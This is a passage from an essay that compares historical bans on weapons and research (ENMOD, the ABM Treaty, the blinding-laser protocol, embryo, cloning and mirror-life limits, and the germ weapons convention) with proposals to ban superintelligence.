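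Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, think the ENMOD treaty is about to become useful. Governments are seriously discussing geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that militaries are now more able to break the treaty, and perhaps have more reason to. Some countries have already written its ban into their military manuals, and Uruguay and Senegal have made breaches a crime. They are surely right that it is easier to have the ban in place before a technique works than to negotiate one afterwards. But dimming the sun over an enemy would probably affect the attacker and its allies too, so a state that can change the climate does not necessarily have a usable weapon. The Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* concludes that, on the usual reading, the treaty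 for now protects the environment from intentional destruction "only at the theoretical level".

States agreed to ENMOD easily because it required them to give up almost nothing. The nearest equivalent for AI would be section 3 of the British draft, the ban on systems that could overpower the state, without the restrictions on precursors. Governments that think superintelligence is a fantasy might well sign that, but they would be giving up very little, and nobody would check what their laboratories were doing.

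### Weapons nobody could name

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, put weather weapons on the UN's agenda in a letter of August 1974 (reprinted by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs). He warned that science might also "create new types of weapons of mass destruction". In 1975 his government proposed a treaty in which states would promise not to develop or manufacture any new type or system of such weapons, and then negotiate which weapons the promise covered.

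That gap was an obvious weakness, and in 1977 the Soviet Union offered a definition. It covered weapons based on scientific principles that nobody had yet used for the purpose, or that nobody had yet discovered, if the effects would be similar to those of known weapons of mass destruction or worse. The Soviet delegation gave four examples:

- devices that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion
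- beams of charged or neutral particles that injure living things
- infrasound, meaning sound too low for people to hear
- electromagnetic radiation that injures living things.

Some weapons on the list were much more feasible than others. Anyone with enough radioactive waste could scatter it, but infrasound is very hard to aim. At seven vibrations a second, its wavelength is nearly 50 metres, and a device would have to be much larger than that to send it in a narrow beam. Particle beams existed in laboratories, but air absorbs or scatters them.

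American and British delegates replied that a treaty couldn't ban weapons that nobody had identified. Inspectors wouldn't know what to look for, and a government accused of a breach could always say that its project was something else. They added that most of the examples were either not new or not weapons of mass destruction. They also worried that a separate treaty on "new" weapons could weaken existing ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, covers germs and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, but a country might use the new treaty to argue that a novel germ fell outside the convention. The Western governments offered to keep the subject under review and to negotiate about particular weapons as people discovered them.

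Western governments had a good argument, but they had already accepted an open-ended definition. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb, and Western governments were still willing to endorse that wording in 1977. They accepted the inclusion of unknown weapons in a definition that placed no duties on anyone, but objected when the same idea became a legal obligation that someone would have to verify.

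The Soviet Union and the United States did agree on one item from the list, radiological weapons, and jointly proposed a treaty on them in July 1979. These are devices, other than nuclear explosives, specifically designed to spread radioactive material and cause harm through its radiation. The material was familiar, and the definition was fairly clear. The US Army had tested such weapons in Utah around 1950 and lost interest.

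Governments never adopted that treaty either. Sweden thought the weapon was too marginal to deserve a treaty and wanted to forbid attacks on nuclear power stations, because such attacks could spread far more radiation. Other countries objected that the superpowers were offering to give up something they didn't have while keeping their nuclear arsenals. The talks continued through the 1980s and faded out in the early 1990s. Other governments had used them to ask for things they wanted more, even though a ban on a useless weapon had looked easy to achieve.

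Without a treaty, countries were free to develop everything on the Soviet list. Nobody is known to have built an infrasonic weapon of mass destruction. Iraq tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and abandoned the project because it produced too little radiation. Since these weapons failed to appear without a treaty, the absence of the weapons ENMOD banned is only weak evidence that ENMOD worked. Meanwhile, Soviet chemists were secretly developing the Novichok nerve agents. The real advance in mass killing came in an already known category of weapon, so a ban on weapons based on unknown principles wouldn't have helped.

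The Soviet definition of 1977 resembles the British definition of superintelligence, since both describe what the banned technology could do but not how it would work. The Western objection therefore has some force against the British bill, though less than it had in 1977. The Soviet treaty would have covered every branch of science, whereas most people who worry about superintelligence agree on which companies and machines to watch. Drafters can therefore add precursors to the definition, as ControlAI did. The Soviet Union could only add examples, and three of the four weapons it named remained speculative.

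### A shield that might not work

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 also had to deal with unknown technology, but its negotiators found a different answer. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to defend their whole territory against long-range nuclear missiles. Each could keep two small defensive sites, a limit they cut to one in 1974. They reasoned that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it.

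In 1972 a missile defence meant radars that found incoming warheads and rockets that shot them down. Everyone knew that lasers or other devices might one day replace them. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote about them, recalled that the Soviet side at first resisted covering such devices, because it saw no sense in limiting what nobody could describe. (Three years later the two governments had swapped arguments.) The treaty they agreed contains three provisions that matter here:

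- Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.
- Article V forbids each side to develop, test or deploy systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
- Agreed Statement D deals with systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone creates one, the two sides must discuss and agree specific limits on it.

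Neither side had to predict what would be invented. Until they had agreed on limits, they couldn't deploy the new device.

Each side monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's. Scher and colleagues want to copy this rule for AI. Satellites could detect a radar station or a missile test, but not work inside a laboratory. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied only once a prototype went into field testing. Research before that point remained legal, so the treaty did not ban work that nobody could have detected.

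President Reagan upset this arrangement in March 1983 by asking scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers and particle beams in space, along with more conventional interceptors. To develop and test space weapons, Reagan's administration would eventually have to break Article V, withdraw from the treaty, or reinterpret it.

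In October 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II defined ABM systems as the kinds that existed in 1972, so Article V covered only those. Lasers, he said, came under Agreed Statement D, which mentioned limits on deployment but didn't forbid development or testing. He argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article V already covered lasers. Critics answered that the word "currently" in Article II showed that its list of components was only illustrative, and that a space-based defence was illegal however it worked. On their reading, Statement D was necessary because the treaty allowed some fixed defences on land, and without the statement either side could have put lasers there.

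The critics' reading seems better. It makes sense of every clause, whereas Sofaer's would let either side develop a laser defence in space, which is odd in a treaty meant to prevent nationwide defences. Smith rejected the reinterpretation, and so did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. The administration said it would keep to the stricter reading in practice, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond it. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading. By then lawyers had spent years arguing over one adverb, even though the treaty's negotiators had thought carefully about future technology.

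While the lawyers argued, the American Physical Society asked a panel of physicists with access to classified information whether directed-energy weapons could work. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser, led the study. Published in 1987, it found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The best chemical lasers produced a little over 200 kilowatts and would have to reach at least 20 megawatts. The panel thought that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research to find out whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

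The physicists said that nobody would know for at least ten years whether a laser shield was possible. SDI's managers complained that this was too pessimistic, but many other physicists thought the whole system was hopeless because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with cheap decoys or more missiles.

The superpowers had already lost a chance at deep nuclear cuts because of this uncertainty. When Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing to halve their strategic nuclear weapons in five years, and they discussed eliminating all of them within ten. Gorbachev insisted that both sides keep to the ABM Treaty for a decade and confine their work on space defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused because he thought the restriction would kill SDI, and he offered to share the finished technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him, pointing out that the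 Americans wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. The summit ended without an agreement.

By the physicists' estimate, Reagan could have confined the programme to the laboratory for ten years and lost little, at least on lasers. The rocket interceptors were closer to testing, so the limit would have set them back more. His main worry was probably political, since Congress might have stopped funding a programme that could not leave the laboratory. He and Gorbachev had also not agreed on what "laboratory" meant. In 1987 Soviet negotiators made a more precise proposal, a list of devices that neither side could launch into space if they exceeded set performance limits. This resembled a compute threshold for AI more than a ban on an idea.

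Gorbachev's behaviour is harder to explain, because his own scientific advisers told him that the shield wouldn't work and that he could defeat it cheaply. But a bad shield matters more when there are fewer missiles. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would be almost useless against 10,000. If each side had cut its forces to 1,000, and the side with the shield destroyed half of the other's in a surprise attack, the shield could in theory stop all the rest. A government that agreed to deep cuts would therefore be relying on its scientists being right that the other side's shield would fail. Soviet officials also worried that research on a shield might produce something else, such as anti-satellite weapons.

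The difficulty eventually passed. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, urged Gorbachev to stop making other agreements depend on SDI, which he compared to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German armies went around in 1940. Gorbachev separated the issues later that month, and by December the two sides had signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles. Agreement on long-range weapons took until 1991. Some of Reagan's admirers think that fear of SDI forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents from the period, concluded that SDI wasn't decisive and that it seriously complicated the talks. He also found that it hadn't dissuaded the Soviet Union from building new offensive missiles and had encouraged work on countermeasures, some of which continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

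The ABM Treaty did restrain the testing of space weapons, mainly because Congress insisted on it. But the United States left the treaty in June 2002, and no country is known to have deployed a laser that can shoot down long-range missiles since then, so physics rather than the treaty explains why beam weapons were not deployed.

This history is worrying for a ban on superintelligence because uncertainty about whether the weapons would work did so much damage. Governments can fight over a technology even when they agree that it probably won't work, especially if one leader thinks it will. Chinese officials might privately agree with LeCun that language models will never become superintelligent, and still be unable to ignore an American programme to build superintelligence from them. Agreed Statement D is a more hopeful precedent. States that can't define a future AI system could still agree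 that nobody may deploy a new kind of system until they have settled the limits on it, though they would need clearer wording than "currently consisting of".

### Lasers that worked

Blinding lasers were different because nobody doubted that they would work. Soldiers had already damaged their eyes in accidents with the lasers armies use to measure distances. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could injure people's eyes from two or three kilometres away. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was officially for jamming enemy sensors but could also have blinded anyone looking through them.

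Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject of blinding lasers in 1986, and the Red Cross spent several years collecting evidence from eye doctors, psychiatrists and weapons experts. The American government resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon announced a policy against using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The following month, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning such weapons, which they added to the 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons, and the US Army cancelled its laser.

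Article 1 of the protocol forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, so a manufacturer can't avoid the ban by adding another. States also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone. The negotiators defined permanent blindness medically, and their definition includes vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200.

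A court could apply most of this fairly easily, because an optician can measure vision and engineers can test a laser's power and wavelength. The designer's intent is harder to establish. Article 3 adds to the difficulty by exempting blindness caused as a side effect of a legitimate use, such as attacking an enemy's optical equipment. A soldier looking through a gunsight may therefore be blinded without anyone breaking the protocol.

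The protocol doesn't ban research, development or possession, and it doesn't provide for inspections. It also doesn't cover rangefinders, guidance systems or dazzlers, which are lasers that blind people temporarily. This made it easy for armies to accept, since they could keep using lasers for nearly everything they already did.

More than 100 states have joined, including China and the United States, and no army is confirmed to have used these weapons to blind soldiers in battle. In 2003 someone in North Korea, which isn't a party, reportedly pointed what may have been a ZM-87 at two American helicopters, without injuring the crews. Lasers have become much cheaper and more powerful since 1995, so technical difficulty can't explain why armies haven't issued them for blinding people.

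The protocol probably deserves some of the credit. It gave defence ministries a reason to cancel projects that were ready to go ahead, and any member that started one would face embarrassment. But commanders hadn't much wanted the weapon. A dazzler can stop a gunner from aiming without permanently blinding him, and an army that blinded its enemies could expect them to do the same. If permanent blinding had been the only way to win a battle, a promise without inspections might not have lasted.

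The AI equivalent of the blinding-laser protocol would ban one harmful use of a system, such as letting an AI launch nuclear weapons on its own, but let everybody keep the system itself. Governments could agree to that while disagreeing about superintelligence, and the protocol is a good reason to try. Supporters of the present bills want a ban that is harder to achieve. They think a superintelligent system would be dangerous before anybody decided how to use it, so their ban has to stop people from building one, whereas the protocol leaves every army free to build the laser.

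## What happened when research was forbidden before anyone could do it?

Biologists have accepted limits that are stricter than the blinding-laser protocol because they forbid the work itself, not just one use of it. Scientists and legislators set several of these limits before anyone could do the work.

### Fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived in a laboratory dish, was born in England in 1978. Scientists could also use such embryos for research, and people disagreed bitterly about whether they should. In 1979 a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made breaking it a crime in 1990.

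Lord Hunt of Kings Heath used this history in January 2026 to argue for an international moratorium on superintelligence. In Hansard he credits Baroness Harding with the point that embryos could survive for only two days when Warnock proposed her limit. That figure is too low, because Patrick Steptoe, Robert Edwards and Jean Purdy, the team behind Louise Brown's birth, had reported in 1971 that they had grown human embryos into blastocysts, which takes five or six days. Harding may have been thinking of fertility clinics, which then usually moved an embryo to the womb after two or three days. But she was right that the limit was well beyond what anyone could do. *Using human embryos in research* puts the record at nine days as late as 2003.

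The 14-day limit had some basis in biology. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and from then on the embryo can't split into twins. Warnock could have set the limit at the streak's appearance, but embryologists might disagree about whether they could see it. She preferred a number because, as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her, "everyone can count up to 14". Advocates of a compute threshold for AI make much the same argument.

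Scientists gave up very little by accepting Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research. It gave them legal permission for work up to day 14, which covered every experiment they knew how to do. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped almost all embryo research. The bill ran out of time, but it showed researchers what they might face without Warnock's limit.

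The test came in 2016, when one team in the United States and another in Britain grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. Warnock's committee had not expected this to take more than 30 years, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14, though only the British team was legally required to. Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that the limit never became part of US law, but American scientists follow it anyway. This is decent evidence that a norm can restrain people without a law behind it, though it would be stronger if continuing had offered the teams more. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Studying early human development* points out that the embryos hadn't developed entirely normally, so a few more days might have taught the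 teams little.

Scientists began asking for a longer limit almost as soon as the old one began to restrict their work. That December, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop on whether to extend it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed embryo culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, and in 2024 the British regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days. The extra two weeks would let researchers study a period of development they can hardly observe now, and perhaps learn why some pregnancies fail. Warnock, who died in 2019, had opposed an extension. She thought the public needed time to get used to the science, and that researchers who hurried might provoke a backlash.

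Others have found a way round the rule. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew stem cells into structures that resemble a 14-day human embryo, without using an egg or sperm. British law doesn't treat these as embryos, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The rule uses a number that anyone can count, the days since fertilisation, but Hanna's models were never fertilised.

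### Cloning people

Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. They had taken the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from an udder cell of an adult ewe and put it into an egg whose chromosomes they had removed. They tried this with 277 eggs and got one lamb.

When scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult's cell, nobody had cloned a monkey that way, let alone a person. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning human beings. California passed a ban on human cloning later that year, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature.

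Britain thought it had already banned human cloning. The 1990 Act forbade replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo, which was how scientists then expected cloning to work, but Wilmut's team replaced the nucleus of an egg instead. The Act also defined embryos in terms of fertilisation, which a cloned embryo skips, and in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that it didn't cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency law that made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb. Higher courts later overturned the judgment because they held that Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos however they were made. A law against superintelligence that described today's language models could go out of date in the same way, and its drafters couldn't count on judges to interpret it as broadly.

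For some years it was unclear whether the bans forbade anything possible. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby called Eve. It never produced the baby or any DNA evidence. In February 2003 the US House of Representatives voted to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate never did. In April, Calvin Simerly, Gerald Schatten and colleagues reported in *Science* that the method seemed hard to apply to primates.

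When a cell divides, a structure called the spindle pulls its chromosomes apart evenly. Simerly and colleagues explained that in monkey eggs, the proteins the spindle needs are concentrated around the egg's own chromosomes, so removing the chromosomes also removes the proteins. The cloned embryos looked healthy under the microscope, but their cells had the wrong numbers of chromosomes, and none of the embryos led to a pregnancy. Simerly and colleagues warned that reproductive cloning of primates might be unachievable with the approaches then available.

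No government is known to have dropped its ban because of this paper. Governments that think human cloning is wrong lose nothing by banning it too early. Keeping the bans was also sensible because the paper described an obstacle to one technique. A year later the same group had found a gentler technique that largely avoided the problem, though it still produced no baby monkeys. In January 2018, fifteen years after experts with good evidence had doubted that humans could be cloned, a team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai introduced Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, two cloned macaques. Macaques are close relatives of humans. Doubts about whether language models can lead to superintelligence also concern current techniques, and they might last about as long.

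In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning the birth of a cloned child. No government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about research cloning. Scientists wanted to make cloned embryos and take stem cells from them without starting a pregnancy. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban this too, partly because they objected to destroying embryos and partly because anyone who could make cloned embryos would be one step from a cloned baby. Britain, Belgium, China and others refused to give it up.

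In November 2003 the UN's legal committee put the treaty off by 80 votes to 79. The General Assembly settled in March 2005 for a declaration, which binds nobody. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase that each government could read as it liked. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The whole world had agreed about the birth of a cloned child and still ended up without a treaty, because one side insisted on adding the precursor. (A good deal of the excitement about research cloning at the time rested on a fraud. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos, and *Science* retracted both papers in 2006. A team in Oregon really did it in 2013.)

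Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human being. Law can't be the whole reason, since many countries have no ban and the United States has no federal one. The US Food and Drug Administration has said, however, that anyone who wanted to try to clone a human would need its permission.

The difficulty of cloning explains the absence of human clones better than the bans do. To produce the cloned monkeys Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the Shanghai team used cells from a fetus and placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, as cloning a living person would require, it placed 181 embryos in 42 surrogates. Two monkeys were born, and both soon died. A doctor who wanted to repeat this in people would have to recruit dozens of women for pregnancies that would nearly all fail.

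Yet people do overcome difficulty when they want the result enough. A South Korean team put more than a thousand embryos into 123 surrogates to produce the first cloned dog in 2005. Companies now clone pets for about $50,000. Bereaved dog owners pay for this, but very few people want a child who is a genetic copy of somebody. Most infertile couples would choose an egg or sperm donor, which is far safer.

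Weak demand and technical difficulty therefore seem to be the main reasons human cloning didn't happen, at least until 2018. Stigma was probably the next most important. It kept reputable doctors and funders away, which left the field to people like the Raelians, who couldn't do it. The law backed up the stigma in the countries with the best laboratories. These causes can't be completely separated, because stigma is one reason nobody practised enough to make cloning easier. Stigma and law probably wouldn't have been enough by themselves, since they didn't stop He Jiankui from using a much easier technique to produce gene-edited babies, also born in 2018. Superintelligence would be hard to build too, but the demand for it is enormous.

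### The pause of 1974

Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, although they already knew how to do them. The year before, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had joined pieces of DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, which is the basis of genetic engineering. The biologists were unsure whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He held off after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

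In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins, or for resistance to antibiotics, that such bacteria didn't naturally carry
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

Berg's group asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop. The group had no legal power over anyone. Scientists seem to have complied anyway, and nobody has documented a breach. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, their leaders mostly knew one another, and nearly all of them depended on public money from agencies that supported the pause.

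The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to replace it with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for riskier work scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed not to do a few kinds of experiment for the time being, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines that bound the scientists it funded.

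Scientists found the NIH guidelines harder to follow when they had more to gain. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The scientists destroyed the results and started again. By then companies had also entered the field, and the guidelines were voluntary for them.

The feared disasters didn't happen. In 1979 NIH scientists reported a direct test in which they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The mice hardly ever became infected, and the virus itself was far more dangerous to them than the engineered bacteria. NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, understandably came to regret it, but by then he knew how the experiments had turned out. During the seven-month pause, his colleagues had found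 a way to continue the research while they learned whether it was dangerous.

Scientists could test the danger on a small scale, by putting one suspect gene into one weakened strain in a sealed room and seeing what happened. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence doubt that anyone could test it this way, and biologists now have the same worry about an organism that doesn't exist.

### Life in the mirror

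Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things use one form of each almost exclusively, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make the opposite forms and join them into mirror proteins and mirror DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works by small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

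Some scientists used to find the idea of creating mirror life attractive. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says that Ed Regis and George Church's book *Regenesis* presented mirror life as unable to affect ordinary organisms or catch their diseases. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for research to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

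In December 2024 Church and some of the scientists who had received that grant joined a group of 38 who urged that nobody build mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they argued that the separateness from ordinary life was the danger. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria that entered through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals or plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness and bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those. Most of the group had initially doubted the danger.

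The signatories thought the capability was at least a decade away. Two of them give 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*. British government advisers were more doubtful. The chief scientific adviser brought a dozen experts together in January 2025, and the meeting notes, published as the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), describe creating mirror life as "extremely difficult if even possible". Scientists would first have to build an ordinary living cell from its parts, and *Microbial Primer* confirms that nobody has done this. They have made a mirror version of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, but not a mirror ribosome, the much larger machine that cells use to build proteins. The field is also small and poorly funded, which is why *Biological risk from the mirror world* put the organism decades away at the current pace, unless AI or something else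 sped up biology.

The British experts also had doubts about the danger. A bacterium whose molecules don't fit ours might escape our immune system and, for the same reason, be unable to invade our cells, and nobody knows how these effects would balance. Some existing antibiotics ought to work on it. Adamala and colleagues partly answer these doubts by arguing that a microbe can do great harm just by growing inside the body, and that nobody could treat whole forests or oceans with antibiotics. But they admit their analysis is uncertain, and Asimov Press counted "may" and "possible" hundreds of times in the 300-page report behind their article. The British notes also say that people won't understand many of the risks unless somebody creates the organism, which rules out the method that settled matters after Asilomar. Scientists can test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules. The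 results could reassure them or alarm them further, but wouldn't show how a whole bacterium would behave in a field.

The dispute about mirror life resembles the one about superintelligence. Experts disagree about whether anyone can build a mirror organism, how long it would take and how bad it would be. Yet the British group, including its sceptics, still wanted to prevent anyone from developing mirror organisms that replicate. They could agree because they saw little to lose. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that mirror life offers no practical benefit. No company's future depends on it, either.

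Official bodies then responded quite quickly, at least with recommendations. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and several philanthropic funders promised not to fund such work. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines before the technology arrives. In July the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. RAND wants the United States to begin by working with the other scientific powers, above all China, because it thinks that working only with allies could set off a race. It also wants this effort to be open, since it considers secrecy unworkable and destabilising.

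The firmest step so far is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It forbids federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and a footnote adds that this includes creating mirror organisms, which the government had funded work on in 2019. Scientists who break the policy can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy can't stop privately funded work, and it acknowledges that doing so would take new legislation. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, said in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The report also noted that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life.

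Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's worry about who might try to create mirror life anyway: people who reject the scientists' warnings, people who think they can control the risk and people who want a weapon. The first two groups would act in good faith. People who doubt the danger have little reason to obey a voluntary code, so a code works worst on those whose doubts make them most likely to try. An AI developer who thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense has just as little reason to obey one.

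### The organism and its ingredients

Almost everyone involved wants to keep mirror molecules legal. The body breaks them down slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, and mirror DNA might store data for a very long time. The proposals differ over which step between a molecule and a living cell to forbid.

Adamala and colleagues would stop people from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They would also consider monitoring purchases of the chemical components of mirror DNA. The British experts set their main limit at anything that can replicate itself, and suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA as one way to enforce it. Some scientists want to stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

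| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | Mirror organisms, research aimed at making them, full mirror genomes, full sets of mirror proteins | Single mirror molecules and most research on synthetic cells |
| Government Office for Science's experts | Anything mirror-image that replicates itself, perhaps also long mirror DNA | Mirror components, including short DNA for drugs |
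| Some scientists cited by WHO | Mirror ribosomes | Mirror molecules that chemists make without one |
| US government | Federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Private research and most work done purely on computers |

The American policy covers research with "a substantial risk" of producing a forbidden result but doesn't name any precursors, so a university would have to decide for itself whether a mirror ribosome comes close enough. The British AI draft uses the same idea but makes a minister list the skills that count. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, an article by five researchers in Issues in Science and Technology, supports a ban on mirror bacteria but criticizes the 2024 statement for not saying which precursors scientists may go on developing. It proposes setting points along the way at which to weigh the risks and benefits again. The Carnegie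 Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, and leaving the choice of technologies to further discussion.

The mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it would bring a mirror cell much closer but might also let drug makers produce mirror proteins in bulk. The British experts said that chemists can't currently make some of the most promising mirror molecules on a large scale. WHO expects better chemistry to meet the need. If WHO is right, giving up the mirror ribosome would sacrifice very little. If it is wrong, the ban would deprive patients of some useful drugs and put the first serious strain on the agreement that has come so easily since 2024.

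## Why have signed bans been broken?

No one who badly wants a mirror organism has yet tested the agreement against making one. The 1972 ban on germ weapons also looked easy to keep, at least to US officials. But Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own germ weapons programme only months before the signing, and they ran it in secret for twenty years.

### Little use to the Americans

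Soon after taking office in 1969, President Nixon ordered the first full review of American chemical and biological weapons in more than 15 years, according to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). National Security Council staff summarised the results that October. They accepted that a small amount of a germ weapon could infect hundreds of square miles, but found "no clearly defined military utility" in the lethal kinds.

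Their reasons were practical. An army couldn't predict the effects of biological weapons well or confine them to its target. A country under attack would take a long time to notice, and longer still to infect the attacker's population in return. In an all-out nuclear war, neither side would also need biological weapons. The weapons also decayed in storage, and replacing the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

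Nixon renounced germ weapons on 25 November 1969. He was giving up a working technology, since the programme had just "reached fruition" after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued to the White House that germ weapons were cheap, so a country that already had nuclear weapons could only lose if poorer countries copied its work.

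Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records Nixon's decision to support a separate treaty against germ weapons, which Britain had proposed. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2014), reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and provisions for inspections from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer germ weapons, but it gives nobody the job of checking that they comply. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

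US officials probably found this risk acceptable. The United States was destroying its own stocks anyway, so Soviet cheating would leave it no worse off if the weapons were as useless as the review had found.

### Very useful to somebody in Moscow

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) tried to explain why Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme at almost the same time as Nixon ended the American offensive one. The documents from the period of the decision are still secret, so he relied largely on scientists from the civilian part of the programme, who hadn't known what the leaders discussed.

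The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since about 1928, using strains found in nature. The new programme would use genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, partly because Stalin had let Trofim Lysenko, a crank, suppress genetics. Biologists who wanted to catch up decided to "play the military card", as Zilinskas puts it, by telling the government that genetic engineering could produce weapons. One of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader.

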